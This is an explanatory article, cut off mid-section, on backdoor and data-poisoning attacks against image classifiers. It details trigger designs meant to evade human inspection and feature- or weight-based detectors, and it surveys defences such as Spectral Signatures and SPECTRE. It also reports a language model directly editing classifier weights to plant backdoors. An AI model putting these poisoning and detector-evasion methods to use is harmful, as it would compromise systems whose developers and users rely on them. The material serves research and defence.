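# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: the defences, and how people's perception of altered images is tested

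## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and how is an attack measured?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a machine-learning model acquires in training. An image classifier is a program that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. One with a backdoor gives normal answers unless an image contains the trigger, a particular pattern, object or transformation that makes it give an answer the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers first described such attacks on image classifiers in 2017, and work on stopping them has grown quickly since. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers that propose defences. For many of the attacks, researchers also claim that the altered images look normal to anyone who checks them. Whether that is true depends on which image a person sees and what the person is looking for.

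### How a classifier learns

Most image classifiers are neural networks. A network passes an image's pixel values through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The weights in these sums, often millions of them, determine the scores an image receives. To set the weights, a developer runs the network on labelled images, measures the error with a loss function, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights in small steps that reduce the loss.

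During training, the numbers inside the network come to track properties of the image that help to predict the label. These properties are called features, and nobody specifies them in advance. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to shapes built out of them. A backdoor depends on the fact that any property that lowers the loss can become a feature, even if a person would think it irrelevant to the label.

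### The stop sign with a sticker

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the standard demonstration of a backdoor attack in *BadNets* (2017). They started from 8,612 images of US road signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a picture of a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. Then they trained an ordinary sign-recognition network on the originals and the copies, without changing the network's design.

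In the training data, plain stop signs had the label "stop" and stickered stop signs had the label "speed limit". The sticker is the only difference between the two, so the loss can fall only if the network learns a feature for the sticker that overrides the features of a stop sign. Gu and colleagues looked for such a feature in a related network, which they had trained to give random wrong answers to stickered signs. In its last convolutional layer (the final stage of feature extraction), they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present.

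They tried three stickers and compared each network with one trained on clean images alone.

| Training | Stickered stop signs read as speed-limit signs | Average accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues judged the averages close enough for the networks to pass a buyer's acceptance test. The averages support that judgement, but the last column shows that the bomb sticker attack lowered accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs by twelve points. A buyer who checked each class separately might have questioned the drop.

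The sticker also worked on a real road sign. The researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it shows that the attack can work on a physical sign but not how often it does. They also retrained the later layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish road signs, as someone might after downloading it for a new task. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the sticker, a drop of 13.3 points. A Swedish network retrained from a US network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points, so much of the backdoor's effect had survived the retraining.

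### Notation and the three basic measures

Write x for an image, y for its correct label, and T(x) for the same image after the attacker has applied the trigger. The attacker picks a target label t and wants a classifier f that behaves in two ways at once:

- f(x) = y for ordinary images
- f(T(x)) = t for images with the trigger, whatever they show

In the road-sign case, T pastes a sticker and t is "speed limit". Later attacks with less visible triggers use a different operation for T and keep the rest of the scheme.

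Three numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class.

In an invented example, a developer has 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal, 5,000 of each. The developer trains a model on 40,000 of them and keeps 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of each animal in both sets. An attacker has added the trigger to 400 of the training images, so the poisoning rate is 400 / 40,000, or 1%. The trained model classifies 9,300 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 93%. This needs to be compared with the accuracy of a model trained without the attack. If that model scores 93.4%, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by only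 0.4 percentage points. To measure the attack success rate, the tester adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class. The model assigns 8,730 of them to the target class, so the attack success rate is 97%.

Counting 9,000 images rather than 10,000 is a convention, and not everybody follows it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out images that already belong to the target class, while the formula in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts every test image. The two results hardly differ for a strong attack, but they differ more when a defence has worked. In the animal example, a model with no backdoor would still correctly assign some 930 of the 1,000 target-class images to the target class, so the broader formula would give an "attack success rate" of at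 least 9%.

Neither accuracy nor attack success rate means much alone. A defence can bring the attack success rate to zero by damaging the model so badly that it never outputs t. Yet among the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy. The poisoning rate indicates how much access an attack needs. Defence papers most often test at 1% or 5%, but an attack can need far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, less than 0.01%, gave an attack success rate above 90% in a face-recognition system.

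### Wrong labels and right ones

BadNets is a dirty-label attack, which means its poisoned images have the wrong label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps its correct label. The attacker puts the sticker only on speed-limit signs and hopes that the trained model will later classify a stop sign with the sticker as a speed-limit sign.

When Turner and colleagues tried this simple approach, it failed. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class. Their explanation is that if the network can already recognise a speed-limit sign from its ordinary features, a feature for the sticker does little more to lower the loss, so the network is unlikely to learn one. Clean-label attackers therefore have to make the poisoned images harder to classify by their content, without changing them so much that the label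 looks wrong.

Clean-label attacks are also limited by the size of the target class, because the attacker can use only images from that class. In the animal example, the limit is 4,000 training images, or 10% of the set. Abad and colleagues point out that the limit is 1% in CIFAR-100, a common test collection with a hundred classes. A clean-label attack may therefore be unable to reach a poisoning rate that would be modest for a dirty-label attack.

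### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Stickers on a stop sign can also fool a classifier that nobody has tampered with. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) trained road-sign classifiers normally, then computed an arrangement of black and white stickers designed to get a stop sign classified as "Speed Limit 45". On a real sign, the stickers worked in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car. This is an adversarial example, an image altered at test time so that an ordinary model misclassifies it.

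The two attacks can look alike on the street, but they require different access and preparation. Eykholt and colleagues had full access to the finished classifier and had to search for a pattern that exploited its existing weaknesses. A backdoor attacker first chooses a pattern, such as a yellow square or a flower, and then arranges for the network to learn it. This requires access before the classifier is finished, but the attack itself then needs no further computation, only someone to place the sticker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its classification of attacks that backdoors are the only kind in the literature to require control over both training data and test data.

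Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs were fixed, because classifiers are meant to respond to particular properties of an image. The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence about human perception, since researchers developed many of the relevant tests for adversarial examples. A typical digital adversarial example has an alteration computed for that one image and kept within a norm bound, a numerical limit on how much the pixels may change, whereas the BadNets sticker is the same on every sign and has no such limit. Evidence that people overlook the alterations in adversarial examples therefore does not by itself show that they would overlook the sticker.

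### Three ways in, and what the defender can see

What others can examine depends on how the attacker gets the backdoor into the model. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) groups the methods by whether the victim takes a dataset, a training service or a finished model from a third party.

| Route | What the attacker controls | What the defender can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Some training images, sometimes their labels | The full training set, the training process, the model, incoming images |
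| Controlling training | The data and settings in actual use, but not the network design the customer asked for | The customer's own clean data, the returned model, incoming images |
| Editing a released model | The weights, sometimes the design | The model file, or only its answers if it runs on another company's server; incoming images |

Further down the table, the attacker has more power and the defender has less. An attack that needs only poisoned data therefore also works in the lower rows, and a defence that needs only the model also works in the upper rows.

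Supplying data requires the least from the attacker. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the victim's model nor the rest of the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how such an attacker could get images into the training set. Very large image collections are often lists of web addresses with captions, and whoever trains on them downloads the pictures later. When a web domain lapses, anyone can buy it and put a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. The buyer cannot rewrite the captions, but can look for domains whose captions suit the attack. At the time, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a collection of this kind.

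The defender on this route has the poisoned images but does not know that they are poisoned. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), for instance, the defender runs the whole training process but has no extra images and does not know whether the dataset is poisoned.

When a customer outsources training to an attacker, the attacker keeps the poisoned images. The customer sends data and a network design, receives trained weights, and measures the model's accuracy on held-out images. Those images are clean, so a backdoored model passes. According to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a defender is likely to see poisoned data or the trigger before the attack only when the backdoor is introduced through data collection.

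An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a released model, without using any poisoned images. Li and colleagues describe an attack that did this to a standard image network by flipping 84 of its 88 million weight bits. Such edits no longer require much specialist work. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), the general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of image classifiers directly, without running the classifiers or seeing any of their data. The edited models assigned every image in the designated trigger sets to the attacker's class. The experiment shows that this is feasible, but not how likely a new request would be to succeed.

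### When a person might look

A person could spot a backdoor attack by looking through the training data before the developer uses it, or by seeing an incoming image as the model classifies it.

People who inspect training data see each image with its label, and a wrong label is the easiest thing to spot. Turner and colleagues tested this with 100 dirty-label images hidden among 50,000. They trained a rough classifier on 1,024 trusted images, used it to rank the full set by loss, and inspected the images with the highest loss. The top 300 contained about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random 300 would on average have contained fewer than one. The other 80 or so ranked lower. Even this much checking is unusual for collections scraped from the web. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks on uncurated data don't need to escape the notice of human annotators.

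At the time of attack, there is no label to check and usually no original image to compare with. Often nobody is looking, either, since nobody reviews each frame from a car's camera. Some attackers therefore use a faint trigger in the training images and a bold one during the attack, which Turner and colleagues also test. Where people are present, a visible alteration can still raise no suspicion, so Eykholt and colleagues shaped their stickers to resemble graffiti.

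Attack papers do not always distinguish between two standards for an altered image. Label preservation requires that people give it the same label as the original, and imperceptibility requires that they cannot tell it has been altered. The stop sign with the yellow Post-it note meets the standard of label preservation, because a driver will still read it as a stop sign, but it fails imperceptibility because the driver can see the note.

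## How do backdoor attacks work, and how have their triggers become harder to see?

The solid sticker in BadNets is easy for a network to learn, but people can easily notice it. Later attackers tried to make triggers that were harder to see but still easy to learn. This is difficult because a fainter trigger gives the network less to learn from, so each family of attacks combines a way to alter the image with a way to get the network to learn the alteration.

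### Patterns laid over the whole image

Chen and colleagues, whose face-recognition attack needed only about 50 poisoned images, also tried mixing a second picture into each photograph. With x for the image, p for the pattern and α for a blend ratio between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is

x' = (1 − α)x + αp

In a blended attack, every pixel moves a fraction α of the way towards the matching pixel of a pattern. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of 100 under a pattern pixel of 200 becomes 110 at α = 0.1. The change is small, but the same pattern appears in every poisoned image while the faces differ. All these images have the target label, so the pattern is the best clue to the label, and the network can add up weak evidence for it across thousands of pixels. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise, and judged that they could blend in the noise at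 a higher ratio before anyone noticed. With this method, 115 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added faint stripes to road signs. The attack is usually called SIG. It changes the brightness of each pixel by

v = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

where j is the pixel's column, m the number of columns, f the number of light-dark cycles across the image and Δ the strength. They used six cycles and a strength of 20. For handwritten digits they chose a ramp that brightens steadily from left to right. A network can pick up a ramp against the plain dark background of the digits, but their tests confirmed that it is hard to detect in a textured photograph, so the best trigger depends on the data. Barni and colleagues themselves described the stripes as almost, though not perfectly, invisible.

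Reflections take a different approach, since a person may see the alteration and think nothing of it. In Refool, the attack that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) present in *Reflection Backdoor*, the poisoned image looks like a photograph taken through glass:

x' = x + r ⊗ k

Here r is another photograph and ⊗ k applies a filter that imitates the glass. The filter can dim the reflection, blur it as if it were out of focus, or double it as a thick pane would. Real reflections differ from scene to scene, so Liu and colleagues varied theirs too, which meant giving up the repeated pattern that blending relies on. To compensate, they trained trial networks on images with candidate reflections, counted how often each reflection then made the networks assign other images to the target class, and kept the most effective ones. Across five datasets, the attack success rate was at least 75.16%, with under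 3.27% of the training data poisoned.

### Changes to shape and colour

Blends, stripes and reflections all add something to the picture. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, argued that people are good at spotting out-of-place content but poor at noticing small geometric distortions. Their attack bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. The attacker assigns a random shift to each point on a coarse grid, four by four in their experiments, and scales the shifts to a chosen average size. The attacker then smoothly interpolates between the points to get a shift for every pixel, and limits any shift that would reach past the edge of the image. The attacker generates this warp once and applies it to every poisoned and triggered image.

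A very weak warp does not work well because the warped images are a small minority and look much like clean ones, so the network treats their labels as random mistakes. With a somewhat stronger warp, the attack success rate came close to 100%, but Nguyen and Tran found that the network was responding to fine traces in individual pixel values instead of the bend. One likely source of these traces is that a shifted point usually falls between pixels, so the software has to average the neighbours. As a result, a few scattered dots could activate the backdoor, and Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches a model for small triggers, could find them.

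To fix this, they added a "noise" mode to training, which applies the warp with random offsets to a further share of the images and keeps their correct labels. These images are also warped, but differently, so the network can reduce its loss only by learning to tell the chosen warp from others. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using the chosen warp on 10% of the training images and noise mode on another 20%. The resulting model assigned 99.55% of triggered images to the target class and still classified 93.55% of the randomly warped ones correctly.

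BppAttack, by Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduces the number of shades in the image. A normal image has 256 levels for each colour channel, and the attack by default rounds them to 32:

T(x) = round(x/255 × 31) / 31 × 255

Rounding changes a value of 100 to about 99, and 103 to about 107. Rounding alone never moves a value by more than about four levels, but it can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as sky. The attack therefore uses dithering, a printing and display technique that passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours so the area keeps its average colour.

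This change is so small that, according to Wang and colleagues, training with the ordinary loss has difficulty converging. They therefore used contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together and pushes those of unrelated images apart. The unrelated images included adversarial examples, computed so that the network would mistake them for the target class. Like WaNet's noise images, these train the network not to treat other small pixel changes as the trigger. The attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.91%.

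Both attacks have less visible triggers than a blended pattern, but they assume that the attacker runs the training. This is a more demanding requirement than that of a blended-pattern attack, which needs only some poisoned images in somebody else's dataset.

### A different trigger for every image

Many defences assume that all triggered images share the same pattern. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, aimed to violate this assumption. They call an attack sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. A fixed blend is not sample-specific, because it uses the same pattern p for every image.

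One attack hides its trigger using steganography, the hiding of messages in other data. An encoder network takes an image and a short string of text and returns an almost identical image with the string hidden in faint noise. A decoder network is trained to recover the string. Training the two together pushes the encoder to keep the noise faint but readable. The noise differs from image to image because the encoder fits it to the content, but the string stays the same, which gives the poisoned images a common feature that a classifier can learn to detect. A defender may search for a single pattern that sends every image to the target class, but this attack does not use one.

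The attacker only needs to supply poisoned images with the target label, although Li and colleagues poisoned a large share of the training set (10%). The "input-aware" attack that Wu, Chen and colleagues describe in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* also uses a separate trigger for each image, but it requires more access because the attacker trains the classifier and a trigger generator at the same time.

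### How correctly labelled images can teach a trigger

Turner and colleagues' first, simple clean-label attack failed because the network could already classify the images by their content, so it made little use of the trigger. SIG and Refool are also clean-label attacks and face the same problem.

Their solution, the label-consistent attack, makes the content harder to use before adding the trigger. One version uses a generative adversarial network, a model that turns short lists of numbers into realistic images. The attacker finds the numbers that best reproduce a bird, say, moves them part of the way towards those for another class, and generates the image in between. The other version uses an adversarial perturbation. With L for the loss of a separate, already trained classifier, the attacker looks for

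x_adv = the image x' within distance ε of x for which L(x', y) is highest

and then adds the trigger while keeping the label y. Turner and colleagues set ε to 300, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of pixel values. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about five levels each. At this limit, every image they inspected still fitted its label. With 75 poisoned images out of the 5,000 in the target class, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes.

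Turner and colleagues also tested their explanation by removing the trigger from the poisoned training images and measuring the network's loss on them throughout training. The loss stayed high without the trigger, but with it the loss was similar to or lower than the loss on clean images. The network was therefore relying on the trigger to classify the poisoned images.

Adding a little random noise to the poisoned images, which makes their content harder to use, usually strengthened the attack, but adding a lot weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on images with hardly any content learns to use the trigger only when an image has no other useful features. At test time, the attacker needs the trigger to outweigh the clear features of a real object. An adversarial perturbation prepares the network for this by adding features of a wrong class that the trigger has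 to outweigh. This would also explain why perturbations worked better than the blurrier generated images.

Attackers don't strictly need to make the content of poisoned images harder to use. In SIG, Barni and colleagues left the content alone and poisoned a much larger share of the target class, usually 20% to 40%. With the digit 4 as the target and the ramp at the same strength in training and testing, the attack success rate was 23% when they poisoned 20% of the class and 67% when they poisoned 30%. Their tasks were simpler than CIFAR-10 and their trigger covered the whole image, so the results are not directly comparable with Turner and colleagues' failed attempt. Still, they suggest that harder content mainly reduces how many images the attacker needs to poison.

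An attacker can also poison too much of the target class. Barni and colleagues write that the network should treat the trigger as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, the network learned to require the trigger and misclassified clean images of that class.

### Choosing a trigger that already resembles the class

In the label-consistent attack, the trigger itself is arbitrary. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, identified this as the reason why such attacks need so many images. They compute the trigger instead, as the pattern δ that makes images of the target class look even more typical of it:

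δ = the pattern within a norm bound for which the sum of L(x + δ, t) over target-class images is lowest

Turner and colleagues alter an image to raise the loss on its correct label, which pushes the image away from its class, and then add an unrelated trigger. Narcissus instead lowers the loss, so that the trigger acts as an exaggerated feature of the class. The network can learn this feature like any other that helps to recognise the class. The trigger is computed much like an adversarial example, except that one pattern has to work for all images and the attacker also gets the network to train on it.

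This method also requires the attacker to know less. Zeng and colleagues describe their trigger as pointing towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mostly on that class's own images, whereas moving an image towards a wrong class requires examples of other classes. Their attacker trains a stand-in classifier on public pictures from a related task, adjusts it using images of the target class, and uses it to compute δ. Someone who contributes only their own photographs to a face-recognition dataset could do this.

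On CIFAR-10, Narcissus achieved an attack success rate of 97.36% with 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, compared with 3.21% for the label-consistent attack at the same poisoning rate. Turner and colleagues reported success with the label-consistent attack at a much higher poisoning rate, so this result gives little evidence of how the two attacks compare at higher rates. On a dataset of celebrity faces, Narcissus achieved 99.89% with three poisoned images out of 12,454.

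### A clean-label attack on generated training images

Developers with few images often enlarge the training set with images from a generative model, which gives an attacker another place to insert poisoned images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that existing clean-label triggers are much less effective on generated images than on natural photographs.

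Their explanation builds on the idea that a network relies more on the trigger when an image's content is hard to use. They add the trigger to target-class images and measure the average probability that a clean classifier still gives to the correct label. A high average means the content is still easy to use. With an existing pixel-level attack, the average was 0.33 for natural images and 0.45 for generated ones in a small subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

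Their own attack, InvLBA, acts inside the image generator. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation of the image, called a latent, and produces a picture by removing noise from it in many steps. The attacker alters the latent z partway through:

z' = (1 + w)z + b

Every poisoned image uses the same values of w and b, which the attacker learns beforehand so that a separate classifier assigns the resulting pictures to the target class. The attacker introduces the change at a step when the picture's broad structure already exists, and the remaining steps make the trigger less visible. Xiang and colleagues report that the method improved the attack success rate by 46.43% on average.

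The explanation is less convincing than the result. With InvLBA, the average probability in the ImageNet subset was 0.38, still higher than for natural images under the older attack. In a collection of pet photographs, the values for natural and generated images were almost the same, at 0.29 and 0.30. The supporting theorem sets an upper limit on the attack's error, and a higher limit means that the attack could fail, not that it will. Some of the improvement may come from optimising the trigger towards the target class, as Narcissus does.

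### Faint in training, bold at test time

Several attacks use a faint trigger in training and a bolder one at test time. This works because a network trained to respond to a faint pattern usually responds more strongly to a bolder version of it.

| Attack | Trigger in the training images | Trigger at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses (Chen and colleagues) | Blended in at 20% | Solid |
| Ramp on digits (Barni and colleagues) | Strength 30 | Strength 30 to 80 |
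| Corner pattern (Turner and colleagues) | Strength 16 | Strength 16 or 255 |
| Narcissus (Zeng and colleagues) | At most 16 | At most 48 |
| WaNet (Nguyen and Tran) | Fixed warp | Same warp |
| BppAttack (Wang and colleagues) | 32 levels per channel | Same |

Strengthening the trigger at test time can make an attack much more successful. In the digit experiment with 30% of the class poisoned, raising the ramp's strength from 30 to 80 brightness levels out of 255 increased the attack success rate for the digit 4 from 67% to 90%. Wherever Turner and colleagues' faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength pattern raised the rate to nearly 100%. They also repeated the pattern in all four corners, because the random cropping and flipping that developers commonly apply in training had made a pattern in a single corner almost useless.

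The Hidden Trigger attack, which Zeng and colleagues used for comparison, leaves the trigger out of the training images altogether. The attacker slightly alters an image from the target class until a network computes similar features for it and for an image from another class with a visible patch. A model trained on such altered images learns to classify the patched image as the target class. The training alterations change pixel values by at most 16 levels, but the patch used at test time is solid.

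A backdoor attack described as invisible may hide only the changes to its poisoned training images, while the trigger added to images at test time is visible. WaNet and BppAttack apply the same operation at both stages, so the description can cover both sets of images.

### Hiding in the features

A trigger that people cannot see can still be easy to detect inside the network. A classifier's later layers turn each image into a list of feature values. After a typical dirty-label attack, the poisoned images in the target class form a separate cluster from the clean ones, and several defences look for this cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer two explanations for the separation in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. To classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the network must respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh everything else in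 the image. It can also learn the trigger as a shortcut, separately from the features it uses for ordinary images.

The Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend attacks counter both tendencies. The attacker adds the trigger to images from all classes but gives only some of them the target label, leaving the rest correctly labelled. The network then has to use the trigger together with the image's content to predict the label, and the features of poisoned images become more like those of clean ones.

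The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker uses weakened, partial triggers in training and the complete trigger at test time. Different poisoned images can receive different parts of the trigger, which spreads their features out further. Adap-Blend uses this method with a blended picture as the trigger, and Adap-Patch uses it with patches.

The attacker only has to supply data, but a person can still see signs of either attack. The poisoned images given the target label are mislabelled, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* that a human inspector can detect the patches in Adap-Patch.

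### Hiding in the weights

The backdoor ends up in the network's weights, whatever the trigger looks like. Xu and colleagues examined 12 attacks and found that even those designed to be hard to detect in the pixels or the features produced a few prominent neurons closely tied to the backdoor. A defender can look for these neurons and remove them, which is called pruning.

They also conjecture that a less visible trigger could make the backdoor more conspicuous inside the network, because the network would need more influential features to turn a small pixel change into a different answer. They base this on earlier findings that some invisible triggers stand out more in the features than those of BadNets or blending.

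Xu and colleagues' attack, Grond, uses a faint adversarial perturbation as the trigger and requires control over training. During training, the attacker repeatedly prunes neurons whose output changes sharply in response to small changes in the input, since a defender would be likely to target them. The backdoor then has to form in other neurons, and it eventually spreads across the whole network, so no small group stands out. The features of triggered and clean images also become hard to separate, which Xu and colleagues describe as a by-product. When they added the same pruning step to older attacks, most became considerably harder to remove with defences that work on the weights.

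## Can poisoned images be found or neutralised before and during training?

A defender who trains the model still has the poisoned images and can act before the backdoor exists. Yet nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model that has already been trained. Another 33% act during training, and less than 5% act before it or are hybrids. They argue that this focus on finished models neglects the stages where a defence could do the most.

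The defender can remove the poisoned images, or keep them and train the network so that it does not learn the trigger. Both approaches depend on some property that separates poisoned images from clean ones.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that property in a network's features. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, backdoor included, and then works through the classes one at a time:

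1. Collect the feature vector R(x) that a late layer computes for every image with that label.
2. Subtract the class average R̄ from each vector, so that the vectors are centred on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector v of the centred vectors, which is the direction in which they spread out most.
4. Score each image by its squared projection on that direction, ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender thinks likely.

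The defender then trains a new network from scratch on what remains.

A made-up class of 1,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, shows why this can work. Each image has two features. Among the clean images, both features average 0, with a variance of 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The poisoned images have the same variances but average 16 on the first feature, which the network uses to recognise the trigger. Across the whole class, the first feature therefore has a mean of 1.6 and a variance of about 24, well above the second feature's 4, so v points along the first. An image at the clean average then scores (0 − 1.6)², or about 3, and one at the poisoned average scores (16 − 1.6)², or about 207.

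Tran and colleagues prove a general version. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average feature vectors of clean and poisoned images, ε the poisoned share of the class, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then some cut-off on the score puts less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The proof does not say why a network would push the groups that far apart. Their explanation is that the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, so training amplifies whatever responds to it. The raw pixels bear this out, since the same procedure failed when they applied it to the images directly.

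The required distance grows as ε shrinks, so the method should fail when too few images are poisoned. With 10 poisoned images in the invented class instead of 100, the variance of the first feature is only about 3.5. The second feature then has the larger variance, so v points along it. The two groups look the same in that direction, so the defence removes clean images.

In their own tests on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, each with a small trigger such as a single coloured pixel. In the runs they highlight, the filter missed at most 7 of 500 poisoned images. With 250, it missed at most 57, in the run where the backdoor had been weakest before filtering. Even in that run, the retrained network assigned only 2.0% of triggered images to the target class, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

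The defender needs no trusted images, but does need an upper limit on the number of poisoned ones. Because the target class is unknown, the procedure removes images from every class, so a cautious limit discards many clean images. With a limit of 500, it removes 750 images from each of ten classes, or about 15% of CIFAR-10, even if nobody has tampered with the dataset.

Later attacks made poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. Even when the defence was given the poisoned class, it flagged 135 images and, for most pairs of classes, none of them was poisoned. Nguyen and Tran also found that the filter could not remove WaNet's warped images. They suggest that older backdoors stood out because a few neurons dominated them.

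### Activation Clustering and SPECTRE

Activation Clustering looks for two groups of images within each class. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, argue that a backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit" for different reasons. For each class, they take the outputs of the last hidden layer, compress them to ten numbers per image, and use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the images into two clusters.

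The difficulty is that k-means always returns two clusters, whether or not anyone has poisoned the class. Chen and colleagues therefore offer three ways to judge the result:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for a class of warning signs it was 0.09 with and without poison.
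- **Reclassification.** The defender retrains without the suspect cluster and then classifies the images in it. If most of them go to another class instead of the one on their label, the cluster is probably poisoned.

Reclassification was the most reliable method in the tests, and it also reveals which class the poisoned images came from. The defender can then correct the labels on those images and continue training. This took 14 passes through the corrected images, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

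On handwritten digits and road signs, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly, but these were easy conditions, with conspicuous triggers and at least 10% of the target class poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that feature clusters do not separate well for subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues found that both Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures detected BadNets images well but did poorly on blended, striped, label-consistent and input-aware triggers. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues similarly consider such filters effective for many patches with wrong labels, but weaker against triggers that vary from image to image.

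*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the failure in the invented example, where the natural variation of clean images hides the poisoned ones. It whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean images have the same variance in every direction. Halving the second feature in the example brings both clean variances to 1, and the 3.5 on the first feature is again the largest.

To whiten the data, the defender must estimate how the clean images vary without knowing which images are clean. SPECTRE, by Hayase and colleagues, uses robust estimators, which are designed to give nearly the right mean and covariance when a small share of the data is corrupt. With 4,096 features per image, these estimators need far more images than a class contains, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to a few dozen dimensions. It then scores each image with a measure intermediate between its squared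 length in all directions and its squared projection on the top direction alone. In one test with 500 poisoned images, removal by the top direction alone missed 118 of them, while the intermediate score missed none.

Hayase and colleagues also made the attack harder to detect by splitting the trigger. Some poisoned images carry one pixel and others carry a different one, and the attacker uses all the pixels together at test time. The table gives the success rate after each defence for an attack that aims to make the classifier label trucks as deer.

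| Attack | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Two pixels, split | 500 | 98.7% | 91.4% | 90.1% | 0.0% |
| Stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the backdoor stronger, because they removed clean images and left the poisoned ones. SPECTRE removed the backdoor in every case. The tests used the true number of poisoned images to decide how many to remove. A defender would have to estimate that number, although Hayase and colleagues report that the choice matters little. The results may also depend on the set-up. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) reports that SPECTRE did little against several simple attacks on a different network.

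### Unlearning what the network learns first

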